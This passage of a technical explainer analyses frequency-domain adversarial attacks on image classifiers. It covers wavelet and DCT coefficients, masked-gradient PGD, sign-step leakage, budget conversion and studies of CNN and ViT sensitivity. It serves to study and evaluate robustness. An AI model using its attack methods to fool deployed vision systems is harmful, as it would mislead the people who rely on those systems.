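Perturbing only the level-3 Haar LL band is therefore the same as perturbing only the block DC coefficients. Raising one coefficient by 1 raises all 64 pixels of its square by 1/8, so the perturbation is the mosaic of flat squares described earlier.

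### Same block, different patterns

Besides the DC coefficient, each block has 63 coefficients in either transform. Their total energy is the same in both because both transforms are orthonormal. All 63 DCT waves cover the whole block, but only three of the 63 Haar patterns do. Another twelve cover 4 by 4 pixels each, and the remaining forty-eight cover 2 by 2 pixels each.

A perturbation that raises a single pixel by 1 changes all 64 DCT coefficients of the block. In a three-level Haar transform it changes only ten coefficients, one in LL and three at each level. The three at the finest level hold 75% of the perturbation's energy, and their location shows which 2 by 2 square contains the changed pixel.

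The Haar transform represents waves less compactly than the DCT does. The slowest AC wave across eight pixels takes one DCT coefficient but spreads over all seven Haar detail coefficients, the largest of which holds 82% of its energy. Photographs contain small, isolated features as well as gradual shading, and on Yaroslavsky's test photograph the Haar transform compacted the energy almost as well as the DCT.

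Zhang and colleagues chose wavelets over the Fourier transform because they were looking for adversarial patches and printed clothing patterns, which occupy only part of a picture. Unlike a Fourier coefficient, a wavelet coefficient gives a rough position as well as a scale, and the position is more precise at finer scales.

The coefficients also depend on where a feature lies relative to the grid. The level-1 Haar details of the row 10, 10, 20, 20 are all zero, because its edge falls between two pairs. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the row becomes 10, 20, 20, 20 and the first detail is −10/√2. Shifting an image by one pixel can therefore move energy between bands even though the picture looks the same.

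### Longer filters

Haar patterns have abrupt jumps. Daubechies (1988), in *Orthonormal Bases of Compactly Supported Wavelets*, constructed a family of longer filters that are smoother and still orthonormal. For each whole number N there is a filter with 2N weights, and the smoothness of the patterns grows roughly in proportion to the length. N = 1 gives Haar. For N = 2, which many papers write as db2, the low-pass weights are

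0.4830, 0.8365, 0.2241, −0.1294.

The high-pass filter uses the same numbers in reverse order with alternating signs. Its output is zero for any constant row and any steady ramp, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, whereas the Haar differences for that ramp are all −1/√2. The first four pixels of the worked row, 52, 55, 61 and 66, are nearly a ramp. Their Haar details are −2.1 and −3.5, but the db2 detail computed from those four pixels is only 0.09.

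Longer filters also separate frequencies more cleanly. A wave at three quarters of the highest frequency belongs among the level-1 details, but according to Daubechies' formula, the Haar filters put 15% of its energy into the approximation. The share falls to 6% for filters with four weights and about 0.01% for filters with twenty. After the transform drops every second sample, this leaked energy looks like a slower wave. "Low-frequency" therefore describes LL only approximately, especially for Haar.

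The drawback of longer filters is that each coefficient depends on more pixels. At level 3, one approximation coefficient draws on 8 neighbouring pixels along a row with the Haar filter, 22 with a four-weight filter and 134 with a twenty-weight filter, which is more than half the width of a 224-pixel image. Longer filters also overlap from one block to the next, so the LL coefficients no longer equal the block DC coefficients.

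### Image borders

The Haar filters need no pixels beyond the border of an image whose sides are even, but a longer filter extends past the end of the row. One remedy is to treat the row as if it repeated, as the Fourier transform does. In the worked row, this creates an artificial jump from 73 back to 52, where the db2 filter produces a detail coefficient of −7.7 that holds 49% of the level-1 detail energy. The approximation keeps only 66% of the energy left after removing the mean, less than Haar's 72%, although db2 is the smoother wavelet. The effect is severe here because the row has only eight pixels, but on a full image it is confined to a margin along the border.

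Anshumaan and colleagues instead fill the space outside the image with zeros, which creates a jump to black at every border that isn't already dark. Mallat avoided this jump by reflecting the image at its borders, as JPEG 2000 does. Reflection works well with symmetric filters because the coefficients are then symmetric too, and half of them are redundant. But Daubechies proved that Haar is the only orthonormal wavelet of finite length with a symmetric averaging pattern, so a smooth, symmetric wavelet with filters of finite length can't be orthonormal.

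### Biorthogonal filters and the loss of exact energy

Cohen, Daubechies and Feauveau, in *Biorthogonal Bases of Compactly Supported Wavelets* (1992), accepted this trade. Their transforms use one pair of filters to compute the coefficients and a different pair to rebuild the image, and the reconstruction is still exact. JPEG 2000 has two transforms of this kind, 5/3 for lossless compression and 9/7 for lossy compression, named after the lengths of their low-pass and high-pass filters. The latest edition cited here, ITU-T's *Information technology* (2024), still provides a reversible and an irreversible transformation.

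The 5/3 transform takes two easy steps. It first predicts every second pixel as the average of its two neighbours and records the error as the detail. In the worked row this gives −1.5, 0.5, −6 and 9, where the last prediction uses a reflected 64 beyond the border. It then adds a quarter of the two neighbouring errors to each of the other pixels, which gives 51.25, 60.75, 68.625 and 64.75. Running the steps backwards recovers the row. (The lossless version also rounds to whole numbers at each step, in a way that remains reversible.)

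To compare energies with the orthonormal case, we multiply the approximation coefficients by √2 and divide the detail coefficients by √2. The total energy is then 30,498 instead of 31,852, so Parseval's identity no longer holds.

Rabbani and Joshi list the L2 norm of the pixel change caused by changing a single coefficient by 1. For an orthonormal transform, this would be 1 in every band. With the scaling just described, the 5/3 filters give values from 0.67 for the level-3 LL band to 1.44 for the level-1 HH band. The 9/7 filters are much closer to orthonormal, with values from 0.97 to 1.05. But JPEG 2000 scales its coefficients differently, so its 9/7 values run from 8.4 down to 0.52. Equal coefficient changes in two bands can then produce pixel changes whose L2 norms differ sixteenfold, so an attacker with an L2 budget must convert the perturbation back to pixels before measuring it.

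### Wavelet packets

A wavelet packet transform also splits the detail bands. In the worked row, the four Haar differences are −3, −5, 9 and −9, divided by √2. Applying the Haar filters again gives sums of −4 and 0 and differences of 1 and 9. The total energy is still 98, but one coefficient now holds 81 of it, because the second split combines the alternating 9 and −9 into a single difference.

Splitting every band at every level gives 4 bands after one level, 16 after two and 64 after three. For a 224 by 224 channel, each of the 64 bands has 28 by 28 coefficients. A transform can also split only some of the bands. With up to three levels, there are 83,522 ways to choose which bands to split, and with orthonormal filters each choice gives another orthonormal transform. The ordinary DWT, which splits only LL, is one of them.

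Dividing an image more finely by frequency makes position less precise. After three rounds of Haar splitting applied to every band, each pattern covers an entire 8 by 8 block, as the DCT waves do, and has the value 1/8 or −1/8 at each pixel. These patterns are the square waves of the Walsh–Hadamard transform. Rabbani and Joshi consider splitting the high-pass output further to be generally of little use for compression. Part 1 of JPEG 2000 accordingly splits only LL, while Part 2 also allows splitting the detail bands.

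## How does a perturbation made in coefficients differ from pixel noise?

An attacker who changes the coefficients of an orthonormal transform can produce exactly the same altered images as one who changes pixels, but the two usually produce very different patterns of perturbation.

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that strongly activate chosen parts of a network, explains that describing an image in other coordinates changes which direction is steepest and how fast a search moves, but not where the best solutions are. Any difference between perturbing coefficients and perturbing pixels must then come from the attacker's rules about which coefficients may change, what counts as a small change, and how the search takes its steps.

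### Where pixel noise ends up

Suppose an attacker adds independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every pixel. The covariance matrix of the noise is σ²I, and after an orthonormal transform T it becomes

T(σ²I)Tᵀ = σ²TTᵀ = σ²I.

The coefficients of the noise are therefore also independent, with the same variance. Moshe, Moscovich and colleagues (2026) prove this as a lemma in *Particle picking with an earth mover's seminorm* and use it to explain how a wavelet score can separate pure noise from faint molecules in electron microscope images. Other kinds of independent noise, such as random changes of +ε or −ε, also spread their energy evenly across the coefficients, but those coefficients need not be independent.

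On average, each wavelet band receives a share of the pixel noise's energy equal to its share of the coefficients, which is 1/4 for the level-1 LL band and 1/64 for the level-3 LL band. The image's own energy is concentrated in the level-3 LL band, which holds 77% of the variance in the simple correlation model used for the wavelet table. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 50 brightness steps and the noise has one of 4, the image's coefficients have a typical size of 351 in the level-3 LL band and about 13 in the level-1 detail bands. The noise coefficients have a typical size of about 4 in both.

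Noise-removal methods rely on this contrast. As *Design of a Simple Orthogonal Multiwavelet Filter by Matrix Spectral Factorization* (2019) explains, shrinking the small wavelet coefficients towards zero removes most of the noise and barely changes the signal.

The even spread depends on the transform also being orthonormal at the image borders. Moshe and colleagues note that the PyWavelets software library meets this condition in its "periodization" mode when the wavelet is orthogonal and the image sides are powers of two. Other ways of padding the border can break orthogonality or produce slightly more coefficients than pixels.

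### What a mask does to the pattern

If the attacker instead puts the same total energy into the level-3 Haar LL band alone, 784 coefficients in a 224 by 224 channel hold the energy that 50,176 shared before. Their standard deviation rises from 4 to 32. The typical change to a single pixel is still 4 steps, but the average brightness of each 8 by 8 square now typically shifts by 4 steps instead of 0.5, because its 64 pixels all change in the same direction, whereas in pixel noise their changes mostly cancel.

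A whole-image DCT mask gives softer patches. If it keeps the lowest 28 of 224 frequencies in each direction, and the kept coefficients are random and independent, the changes to neighbouring pixels have a correlation of about 0.97, which falls to roughly zero at a distance of 8 pixels. In Guo and colleagues' examples, the perturbations become smoother as the band of allowed frequencies shrinks.

Independent noise is only a baseline, because a pixel attack follows the gradient, which has structure. *Feature Visualization* traces some of the gradient's high-frequency content to strided convolutions and pooling layers, which create checkerboard patterns in it. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) finds that nearby gradient entries are correlated, even when reduced to their signs. A pixel perturbation can therefore already favour certain frequencies, which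 depend on the model and its training data.

A mask limits which coefficients an attack can change, so it can't reduce the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network. Guo and colleagues measured the increase with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which balances the size of a perturbation against its effect on the class scores. The mean squared error rose from 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ when the attack could change all 150,528 values to 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ when it could change only 2,352 low-frequency coefficients. That is about 2.5 times the energy, or 1.6 times the L2 norm. The attack succeeded on every image in both settings.

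### Equal energy, unequal pixel changes

The pixel changes caused by one coefficient are its change multiplied by its pattern. The block DCT pattern (1,1), which completes half a cycle in each direction, has a largest value of ¼cos²(π/16), or about 0.24. Changing its coefficient by 64 brightness steps therefore changes some pixels by about 15.4. The same change has very different effects elsewhere:

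| Value changed by 64 | L2 norm | Largest pixel change | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| One level-1 Haar coefficient | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| Block DCT coefficient (1,1) | 64 | 15.4 | 64 |
| Block DCT coefficient (7,7) | 64 | 15.4 | 64 |
| Block DCT coefficient (4,4) | 64 | 8 | 64 |
| Block DC coefficient | 64 | 8 | 64 |
| Whole-image DCT coefficient (1,1), 224 by 224 | 64 | 0.57 | 50,176 |

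All of these perturbations have the same L2 norm. Some differ in L-infinity norm, but not according to frequency. Pattern (1,1) is a gradual shading across the block, while (7,7) changes sign from each pixel to the next. They contain the same 64 magnitudes in a different order, so a norm that depends only on the sizes of the pixel changes cannot distinguish them. Such a norm also cannot distinguish a change to the DC coefficient that shifts the whole block by 8 from a change to coefficient (4,4) that raises half the pixels by 8 and lowers the rest by 8.

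### Converting one budget into another

An L2 budget needs no conversion, but for an L-infinity budget there are only bounds. With n values,

‖Tδ‖∞ ≤ ‖Tδ‖₂ = ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n ‖δ‖∞.

If no pixel of an 8 by 8 block may change by more than 8 steps, no coefficient can change by more than √64 × 8 = 64. With the other coefficients fixed, the DC coefficient can change by the full 64, but coefficient (1,1) can change by only 33 because the peaks in its pattern reach the pixel limit first. Conversely, if every coefficient of the block may change by up to c, a pixel can change by at most 8c. *Improving Model Generalization by On-manifold Adversarial Augmentation in the Frequency Domain* (2023) uses inequalities of this kind to turn a pixel budget into a wavelet budget. Its perturbation multiplies the image's wavelet coefficients instead of adding to them, so a coefficient of zero stays zero.

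Some attacks set their limits directly in coefficients. *T-MLA* (2025), an attack on neural image compression, gives each wavelet band its own L-infinity limit, including the approximation band. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) limits the change to each DCT coefficient according to how visible changes at that frequency are, and sets no limit in pixels. *DCT-Shield* (2025), which alters photographs to protect them from AI editing tools, runs PGD on block DCT coefficients that JPEG has rounded. To survive compression, the perturbation must move at least one coefficient by a full rounding level.

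Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, argue that the usual pixel norms don't reflect the geometry of the transform. They propose a weighted norm instead. For an orthonormal transform with coefficients cₖ and weights dₖ, a limit of this type would be

Σₖ dₖcₖ² ≤ ε²,

where a large weight makes a wave expensive to use. The allowed perturbations form an ellipsoid, which becomes the ordinary L2 ball when all the weights are 1. Their own transform is a Gabor frame, a set of localised waves with more coefficients than pixels, so the energy in coefficients need not equal the energy in pixels.

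To compare their attack with L-infinity attacks, Kouni and colleagues choose budgets that give the two sets of allowed perturbations the same volume, but equal volume is a loose match. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the same rule would turn a limit of 4/255 per value into an L2 ball of radius 2.9, which allows a single value to cross its entire range. Part of the advantage they report over L-infinity attacks may therefore come from the budget.

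### The gradient in coefficients

If a perturbation is a sum of patterns pₖ with coefficients cₖ, then raising cₖ slightly changes each pixel i in proportion to pₖ(i). The chain rule gives

∂L/∂cₖ = Σᵢ pₖ(i) ∂L/∂δᵢ.

The gradient with respect to the coefficients is Tg, the transform T applied to the pixel gradient g. An attacker can compute it with the usual backward pass through the network and one DCT.

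A plain gradient step is the same whether it is taken in coefficients or in pixels. If g is the pixel gradient, α the step size and T an orthonormal transform, the step in coefficients is αTg, and converting it back to pixels gives Tᵀ(αTg) = αg. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves more generally, for methods that train networks, that rotating the coordinates does not affect plain gradient descent but does affect sign steps and Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, notes that among the norms built from powers of the individual entries, only L2 is unchanged by every rotation.

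This casts doubt on one proposed explanation for the success of an attack that combines the frequency and spatial domains. In *Leveraging Information Consistency in Frequency and Spatial Domain for Adversarial Attacks*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compute the gradient in DCT coefficients, convert it back to pixels and compare its sign with that of the ordinary pixel gradient. They treat agreement between the two signs as extra information. With an orthonormal DCT, the signs must agree everywhere because the converted gradient is identical to the pixel gradient. Jin and colleagues report that their method raised success rates by an average of 5.23 percentage points. If that gain is real, it must come from something else, such as a differently scaled transform or another detail of the implementation.

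### Masking the gradient

The change of coordinates becomes useful once the attacker discards some frequencies. Let M be the frequency mask, written as ones and zeros. The masked gradient is

g_M = Tᵀ(M ⊙ Tg),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In the two-pixel example, the gradient (3, 1) has coefficients (4/√2, 2/√2). Dropping the difference d leaves (4/√2, 0), which is (2, 2) in pixels. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, use the masked gradient in a method they call DCT-PGD. With an L-infinity budget the update is

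δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α · sign(g_M)),

and with an L2 budget it is

δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α · g_M/‖g_M‖₂).

Π is the same projection as in ordinary PGD.

Sharma and colleagues get the same kind of gradient by placing the mask inside the loss, so that the network always receives the image plus a masked perturbation. Kouni and colleagues give a general formula for earlier frequency attacks in which the mask applies to the image and perturbation together. With this formula, the gradient describes how the network responds to a filtered photograph, but the finished adversarial image contains the unfiltered one.

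A filter can also weaken frequencies without removing them. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) applies a low-pass filter to the gradient, and *Feature Visualization* describes blurring the gradient. Blurring slows the growth of high frequencies, but they still appear if the gradient keeps adding to them over many steps.

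### Optimising the coefficients directly

An attacker can directly optimize the perturbation's coefficients in the chosen band and fix all the others at zero, instead of masking a pixel gradient. Every perturbation tried during the search then stays in that band. Guo and colleagues used this approach in their Carlini–Wagner test.

If each step is proportional to the gradient, or to the gradient divided by its L2 norm, optimising the coefficients directly follows the same path as masking. The methods differ when the optimiser treats entries separately. For example, a sign step on the pixels controls the largest pixel change but can leave the band. Taking the sign step on the coefficients instead keeps the perturbation in the band, but no longer controls the largest pixel change.

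The wavelet attack by Anshumaan and colleagues takes sign steps of 0.05 on the coefficients, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For the level-1 Haar transform, a step on LL alone changes each pixel by 0.025, within their L-infinity budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). A step on all four bands changes either every pixel in a 2 by 2 square by 0.05 or only one of them by 0.1, depending on the signs. Both changes exceed the budget, so the attack has to clip the pixels afterwards.

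Their attack also starts from random pixel noise, which has three quarters of its energy in the detail bands. If the attacker then updates only LL, the updates don't remove that noise, so an "LL attack" of this kind can end with energy in every band.

### Why the sign step leaks

Leakage is the share of a perturbation's energy that lies outside the chosen band. *Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2022) studies attacks on radio signals and aims to minimise this share. In images, the sign step can cause a lot of leakage.

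Take a row of eight pixels and a mask that keeps only wave 1, the slowest AC wave. The masked gradient is proportional to

0.49, 0.42, 0.28, 0.10, −0.10, −0.28, −0.42, −0.49.

Taking signs replaces this smooth slope with a sharp step:

1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1.

The DCT of the step is 2.56, −0.90, 0.60 and −0.51 at waves 1, 3, 5 and 7. Wave 1 holds 6.57 of the 8 units of energy, so 18% has leaked into faster waves. The same operation on pattern (1,1) of an 8 by 8 block leaks 33%. With a whole-image mask that keeps the lowest 28 of 224 frequencies in each direction, the soft blotches become flat patches with hard edges. The leakage is then a little over a quarter if the masked gradient resembles random noise within the band.

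An L2 step only divides the masked gradient by its length, so in the example it contains only wave 1. Projecting onto an L2 budget also only shrinks the perturbation. Maiya and colleagues accordingly note that their L2 perturbations stay inside the chosen frequencies, while their L-infinity ones do not. They kept the sign step so that the method would work with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing robustness.

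To a first approximation, the sign step raises the loss as much as any step of the same L-infinity size can when only the masked gradient counts. But this comparison includes steps that leave the band. If each step must stay in a band with many waves, finding the best one generally means solving a linear programme, a constrained optimisation problem with no simple formula. In the eight-pixel row, the best step within the band is wave 1 scaled until its largest entry is 1. Its coefficient is 2.04 instead of the sign step's 2.56, so the first-order gain in the loss is 20% smaller.

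Another option is to apply the mask again after the sign step, as *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) does before clipping to the L-infinity budget. In the example, the second mask removes all the leaked energy but raises the two end pixels to a magnitude of 1.26. If the budget is 1, clipping them causes new leakage of less than 1% of the remaining energy. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024) avoids the sign function by projecting the gradient onto the allowed frequencies and stepping in that direction, which leaves no energy outside them.

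### Clipping to valid pixel values

Even an L2 perturbation that starts inside the band may leave it when the altered image is clipped, as attacks usually do to keep pixel values between 0 and 255. Clipping never makes a pixel's change larger, and it has no effect where the altered values are already valid. In very bright areas, however, it removes increases in brightness and keeps decreases, and in very dark areas it does the reverse.

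Suppose all eight pixels of a row are at 255, and the attacker adds wave 1 with a peak of 8 steps. The first four pixels can't get brighter, so the actual changes are

0, 0, 0, 0, −1.6, −4.5, −6.8, −8.

The perturbation has lost half its energy. Of the remaining energy, half is in wave 1, 41% is in the DC coefficient and 9% is in waves 2, 4 and 6. The perturbation now darkens the row, although it was supposed to leave the average brightness unchanged.

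Saving the result as an 8-bit image also rounds every value to a whole brightness step. If the original values were whole numbers, any change smaller than half a step disappears. The whole-image wave in the table has an L2 norm of 64 steps but changes no pixel by more than 0.57 of a step, so rounding removes it almost everywhere and leaves one-step changes near the four corners.

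## Are neural networks more easily fooled at high or at low frequencies?

Whether a network is more easily fooled at high or at low frequencies varies from network to network. In 2019 and 2020, several researchers concluded that adversarial perturbations work mainly through high frequencies. Later measurements support this for ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 but not for those trained on ImageNet. The network's design also seems to matter. Some of the early disagreement arose because researchers were measuring different things.

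### The case for high frequencies

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. They show eight test images for which a ResNet-18 correctly labeled both the original and the high-frequency part alone, in which a person can see almost nothing. The network mislabeled the low-frequency part, even though it looked nearly the same as the original. They argue that training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, visible or not, so an attacker can change the invisible patterns without anyone noticing. They selected the eight images as illustrations, so these don't show how common the effect is.

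Smoothing the filters in a network's first layer makes it respond less to high frequencies. In one test, this raised accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03 from 0.3% to 8.6%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 85.6% to 63.1%. Weakening the network's response to high frequencies therefore removed only a little of its vulnerability.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, mapped where attacks change an image. They attacked a VGG-19 network on 200 CIFAR-10 images with FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and SimBA, a query-based attack that tries random changes and keeps those that lower the model's confidence in the correct class. For each DCT coefficient k, they calculated the average relative change,

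RCT(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ |Tx′ᵢ(k) − Txᵢ(k)| / |Txᵢ(k)|,

where xᵢ is an original image, x′ᵢ is its altered version and N is the number of images. In all four maps the middle and high frequencies changed most and the low frequencies very little. The paper takes this as the reason why people don't notice the perturbations. But the budgets were 0.15 for FGSM and PGD and 0.2 for SimBA. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, this allowed changes of 38 and 51 brightness steps, far more than the usual 8.

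The same paper offers a mathematical argument. The sum of the absolute pixel changes, called the L1 norm, is at least as large as the change in the zero-frequency Fourier coefficient. The paper infers that attacking low frequencies takes larger pixel changes. However, every Fourier wave has magnitude 1 at every pixel, so the same inequality holds at every frequency:

‖δ‖₁ = Σₙ |δ(n)| ≥ |Σₙ δ(n) exp(−2πikn/N)| for every k,

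where N is now the number of pixels. The bound therefore gives an attacker no reason to prefer high frequencies.

### What relative change measures

Relative change is the change in a coefficient divided by its value in the original image, which is usually tiny at high frequencies. In the eight-pixel row used earlier, the DC coefficient is 177.5, coefficient 1 is −14.4 and coefficient 6 is −0.7. If a perturbation changes every coefficient by exactly 1, the relative change is 0.6% for the DC coefficient, 7% for coefficient 1 and about 139% for coefficient 6. A map of these values would make the attack look high-frequency, although the perturbation has the same energy at every frequency.

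The choice of measure can reverse which frequency appears to change more. If the perturbation changes coefficient 1 by 4 and coefficient 6 by 0.5, it has 64 times as much energy at the low frequency, but the relative change is 28% at the low frequency and 70% at the high one.

For a photograph whose power falls as 1/f², the typical size of a coefficient falls as 1/f, so noise with equal energy at all frequencies produces a relative change that grows in proportion to f. Along one side of a 32-pixel image, the relative change is 31 times as large at frequency 31 as at frequency 1. The average relative change is also unstable, because a coefficient can be close to zero. If an attack changes a coefficient of 0.01 by 1, the relative change is 100, and that image alone adds 0.5 to an average over 200 images.

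The maps show that the attacks' changes to fine detail were large relative to the amount of fine detail in the images, but not that most of the perturbation's energy was in fine detail.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, had already examined perturbations without this division. They ran PGD on every image in a test set and averaged the size of each Fourier coefficient of the perturbations. For a normally trained network, the energy was spread evenly over the frequencies, much as in random pixel noise. Yin and colleagues call these perturbations more high-frequency only in comparison with natural images, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations had more energy at low frequencies. They concluded that adversarial examples are not strictly a high-frequency phenomenon.

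### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The question of which frequencies matter can mean three things: which frequencies contain most of the perturbation's energy when an attack is unrestricted, which frequencies an attack can be restricted to and still succeed, and which frequencies the model needs to classify unaltered images. The answers can differ even for a very simple model.

Suppose a classifier uses only two coefficients of an image, a low-frequency one with value 100 and a high-frequency one with value 2. It multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 5, adds the results to get a score of 110, and labels the image "dog" if the score is above 95. An attacker must lower the score by at least 15 to change the label.

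| Question | Low-frequency coefficient | High-frequency coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Share of energy in the smallest unrestricted attack | 4% | 96% |
| L2 norm needed to change this coefficient alone and reach the threshold | 15 | 3 |
| Score after removing this coefficient | 10, wrong label | 100, correct label |

The classifier relies on the low frequency to recognise the dog, but an unrestricted attack acts almost entirely on the high one. An attack restricted to the low frequency still works if the budget is five times as large. This is because an attack's effect depends only on the weights, while a coefficient's contribution to the score depends on the weight multiplied by the coefficient. A tiny coefficient with a large weight therefore adds little to the score but is easy to exploit.

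### Where unrestricted attacks put their energy

Maiya and colleagues compared CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with images of 64 by 64 pixels. They ran PGD on ResNet-18 networks and calculated the gradient of the highest class score with respect to the perturbation. They converted it into the 64 frequencies of the 8 by 8 block DCT and averaged the results over each validation set.

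For the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the gradient was strongest at higher frequencies, and adversarial training moved it towards lower ones. For TinyImageNet and ImageNet, the gradient was already strongest at low to middle frequencies before adversarial training, which concentrated it further. The early view was based largely on CIFAR-10, and Maiya and colleagues argue that researchers generalised too readily from that dataset.

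Their maps use histogram equalisation, which spreads the values evenly over the colour scale, so the maps show which frequencies rank highest but not by how much.

Image size could instead explain the difference between datasets. If extended across the whole image, the slowest AC wave in an 8-pixel block would complete 2 cycles in a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image but 14 in a 224-pixel ImageNet image. If the ImageNet image were shrunk to 32 pixels, those 14 cycles would be close to the limit of 16 that its pixel grid can represent. The same feature of an object can therefore count as low-frequency in one dataset and high-frequency in the other.

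To test whether image size explains the difference between datasets, Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images with a bicubic filter, trained new networks on them and measured the gradients again. They report similar behaviour at the smaller sizes, so pixel count alone doesn't explain the difference. The pattern also held for VGG-16 networks and for attacks with an L2 budget. They conclude that adversarial examples depend on the dataset and are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon. They don't identify which property of the images or labels is responsible.

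In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) applied the Fourier transform to the gradient at the input. They found that each model was consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depended on the training method and architecture as well as the dataset.

More recent spectra fit this account. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares PGD perturbations computed against three kinds of classifier: one with standard training, one with adversarial training, and a linear classifier on the internal activations of a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The attacks used 20 steps of PGD, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The paper then averages the sizes of the perturbations' Fourier coefficients.

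On CIFAR-10, the perturbations against the diffusion-based classifier had relatively little high-frequency content and resembled those against the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, the standard classifier relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, as Maiya's results would suggest, but it relied on middle frequencies the most of the three. The standard and adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers were vision transformers, and the diffusion model worked on images that a separate encoder had already compressed, so the architecture and the encoder may account for part of the pattern.

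Huang and colleagues scaled each spectrum to run from 0 to 1, so they compared the shapes of the spectra, not how strongly each model reacts. A classifier can have a spectrum like a robust model's without being robust. The diffusion-based classifier withstood small perturbations on CIFAR-10 better than the standard one, but it needed robust training to be competitive.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

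The frequencies that hold most of a perturbation's energy need not be the ones that fool the network. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, looked for the frequencies that make ordinary, unrestricted attacks harmful. They passed the attacked images, and the originals for comparison, through a low-pass filter and raised its cutoff step by step.

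When a low-pass filter kept very few frequencies of CIFAR-10 images, convolutional networks did equally badly on the original and attacked images, because both were too blurred. As the filter let more frequencies through, accuracy on the originals rose to its normal level, while accuracy on the attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. The harmful part of the perturbation therefore lay mostly at middle and high frequencies.

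Vision transformers cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Chen and colleagues tested three of them, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, and found a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between original and attacked images already at low and middle frequencies. The gap then widened quickly. The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and with FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack perturbations.

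Filtering blurs the photograph as well as the perturbation. Chen and colleagues avoided this in a second test by combining the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of the original, and vice versa. The middle and high frequencies of the attacked image did most to fool a standard ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies did most to fool an adversarially trained one. This agrees with what Maiya and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

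None of these tests restricted the attacker's search to one frequency band. A transformer's errors at low frequencies show that an ordinary attack has harmful low-frequency components, but they don't show how small a purely low-frequency attack could be and still fool the network. Chen and colleagues also note that image size and resolution affect the frequency at which accuracy peaks, so architectures can be compared fairly only on images of the same size.

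They suggest that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks. However, the attacks in their experiment were not designed to account for the filter, and an attacker who knows about it can search the remaining frequencies. Yin and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that such a search would find errors easily.

Their amplitude maps have the same problem as relative change. The maps plot log(|adversarial| / |natural|), the logarithm of the ratio between the attacked image's coefficient and the original's. If an attack raises one coefficient from 100 to 101 and another from 1 to 2, both grow by 1, but the logarithm is 0.01 for the first and 0.69 for the second.

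### Where restricted perturbations succeed

Yin and colleagues compared frequencies by adding one Fourier wave at a time to images, with a random sign in each colour channel, and recording the error rate. Every wave had the same L2 norm. They called the resulting set of error rates a Fourier heat map. On CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 randomly chosen test images and a norm of 4, eight times the usual L2 budget. A normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training with random noise both made networks much more resistant at high frequencies and somewhat less resistant at the lowest ones.

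Yin's ImageNet heat map, with a norm of 15.7, showed the same weakness everywhere except at the lowest frequencies. Some single waves reduced accuracy to below 30%. This can be consistent with Maiya's finding that ImageNet networks are most sensitive at low to middle frequencies, because the map covers only the 63 by 63 lowest frequencies. It stops at 31 cycles across the image, while a 224-pixel image can represent 112. In an 8-pixel block, 31 cycles across the image corresponds to roughly wave 2 of 7. Most of the frequencies where Yin's map shows weakness are therefore low on Maiya's scale.

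A heat map also shows the effect of only fixed waves, whereas an attacker can adapt the perturbation to each image. Maiya and colleagues tested such adaptive attacks by running PGD on one of the 64 block frequencies at a time, using the masked gradient described earlier. The L-infinity budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the other two datasets. The attacker could choose a separate amount for each block and colour channel, so each attack controlled 48 coefficients in a CIFAR-10 image and 2,352 in a 224 by 224 image.

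On CIFAR-10, higher-frequency attacks were more successful against the normally trained network, while lower-frequency attacks were more successful against the adversarially trained one. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, adversarial training improved accuracy at every frequency but did not reverse which attacks were more successful. The trends were the same when the spectrum was divided into 16 bands and the attack was a frequency-limited version of AutoAttack, although the budgets were slightly lower for the normally trained CIFAR-10 network.

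These attacks spread beyond a single frequency because of the sign-step leakage described earlier. The lowest-frequency patterns leak into higher frequencies as much as the highest-frequency patterns leak into lower ones, so the leakage probably makes low- and high-frequency attacks look more alike than they are. The L2 check by Maiya and colleagues avoids this problem, but it covers only the gradient maps.

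### Vision-language models

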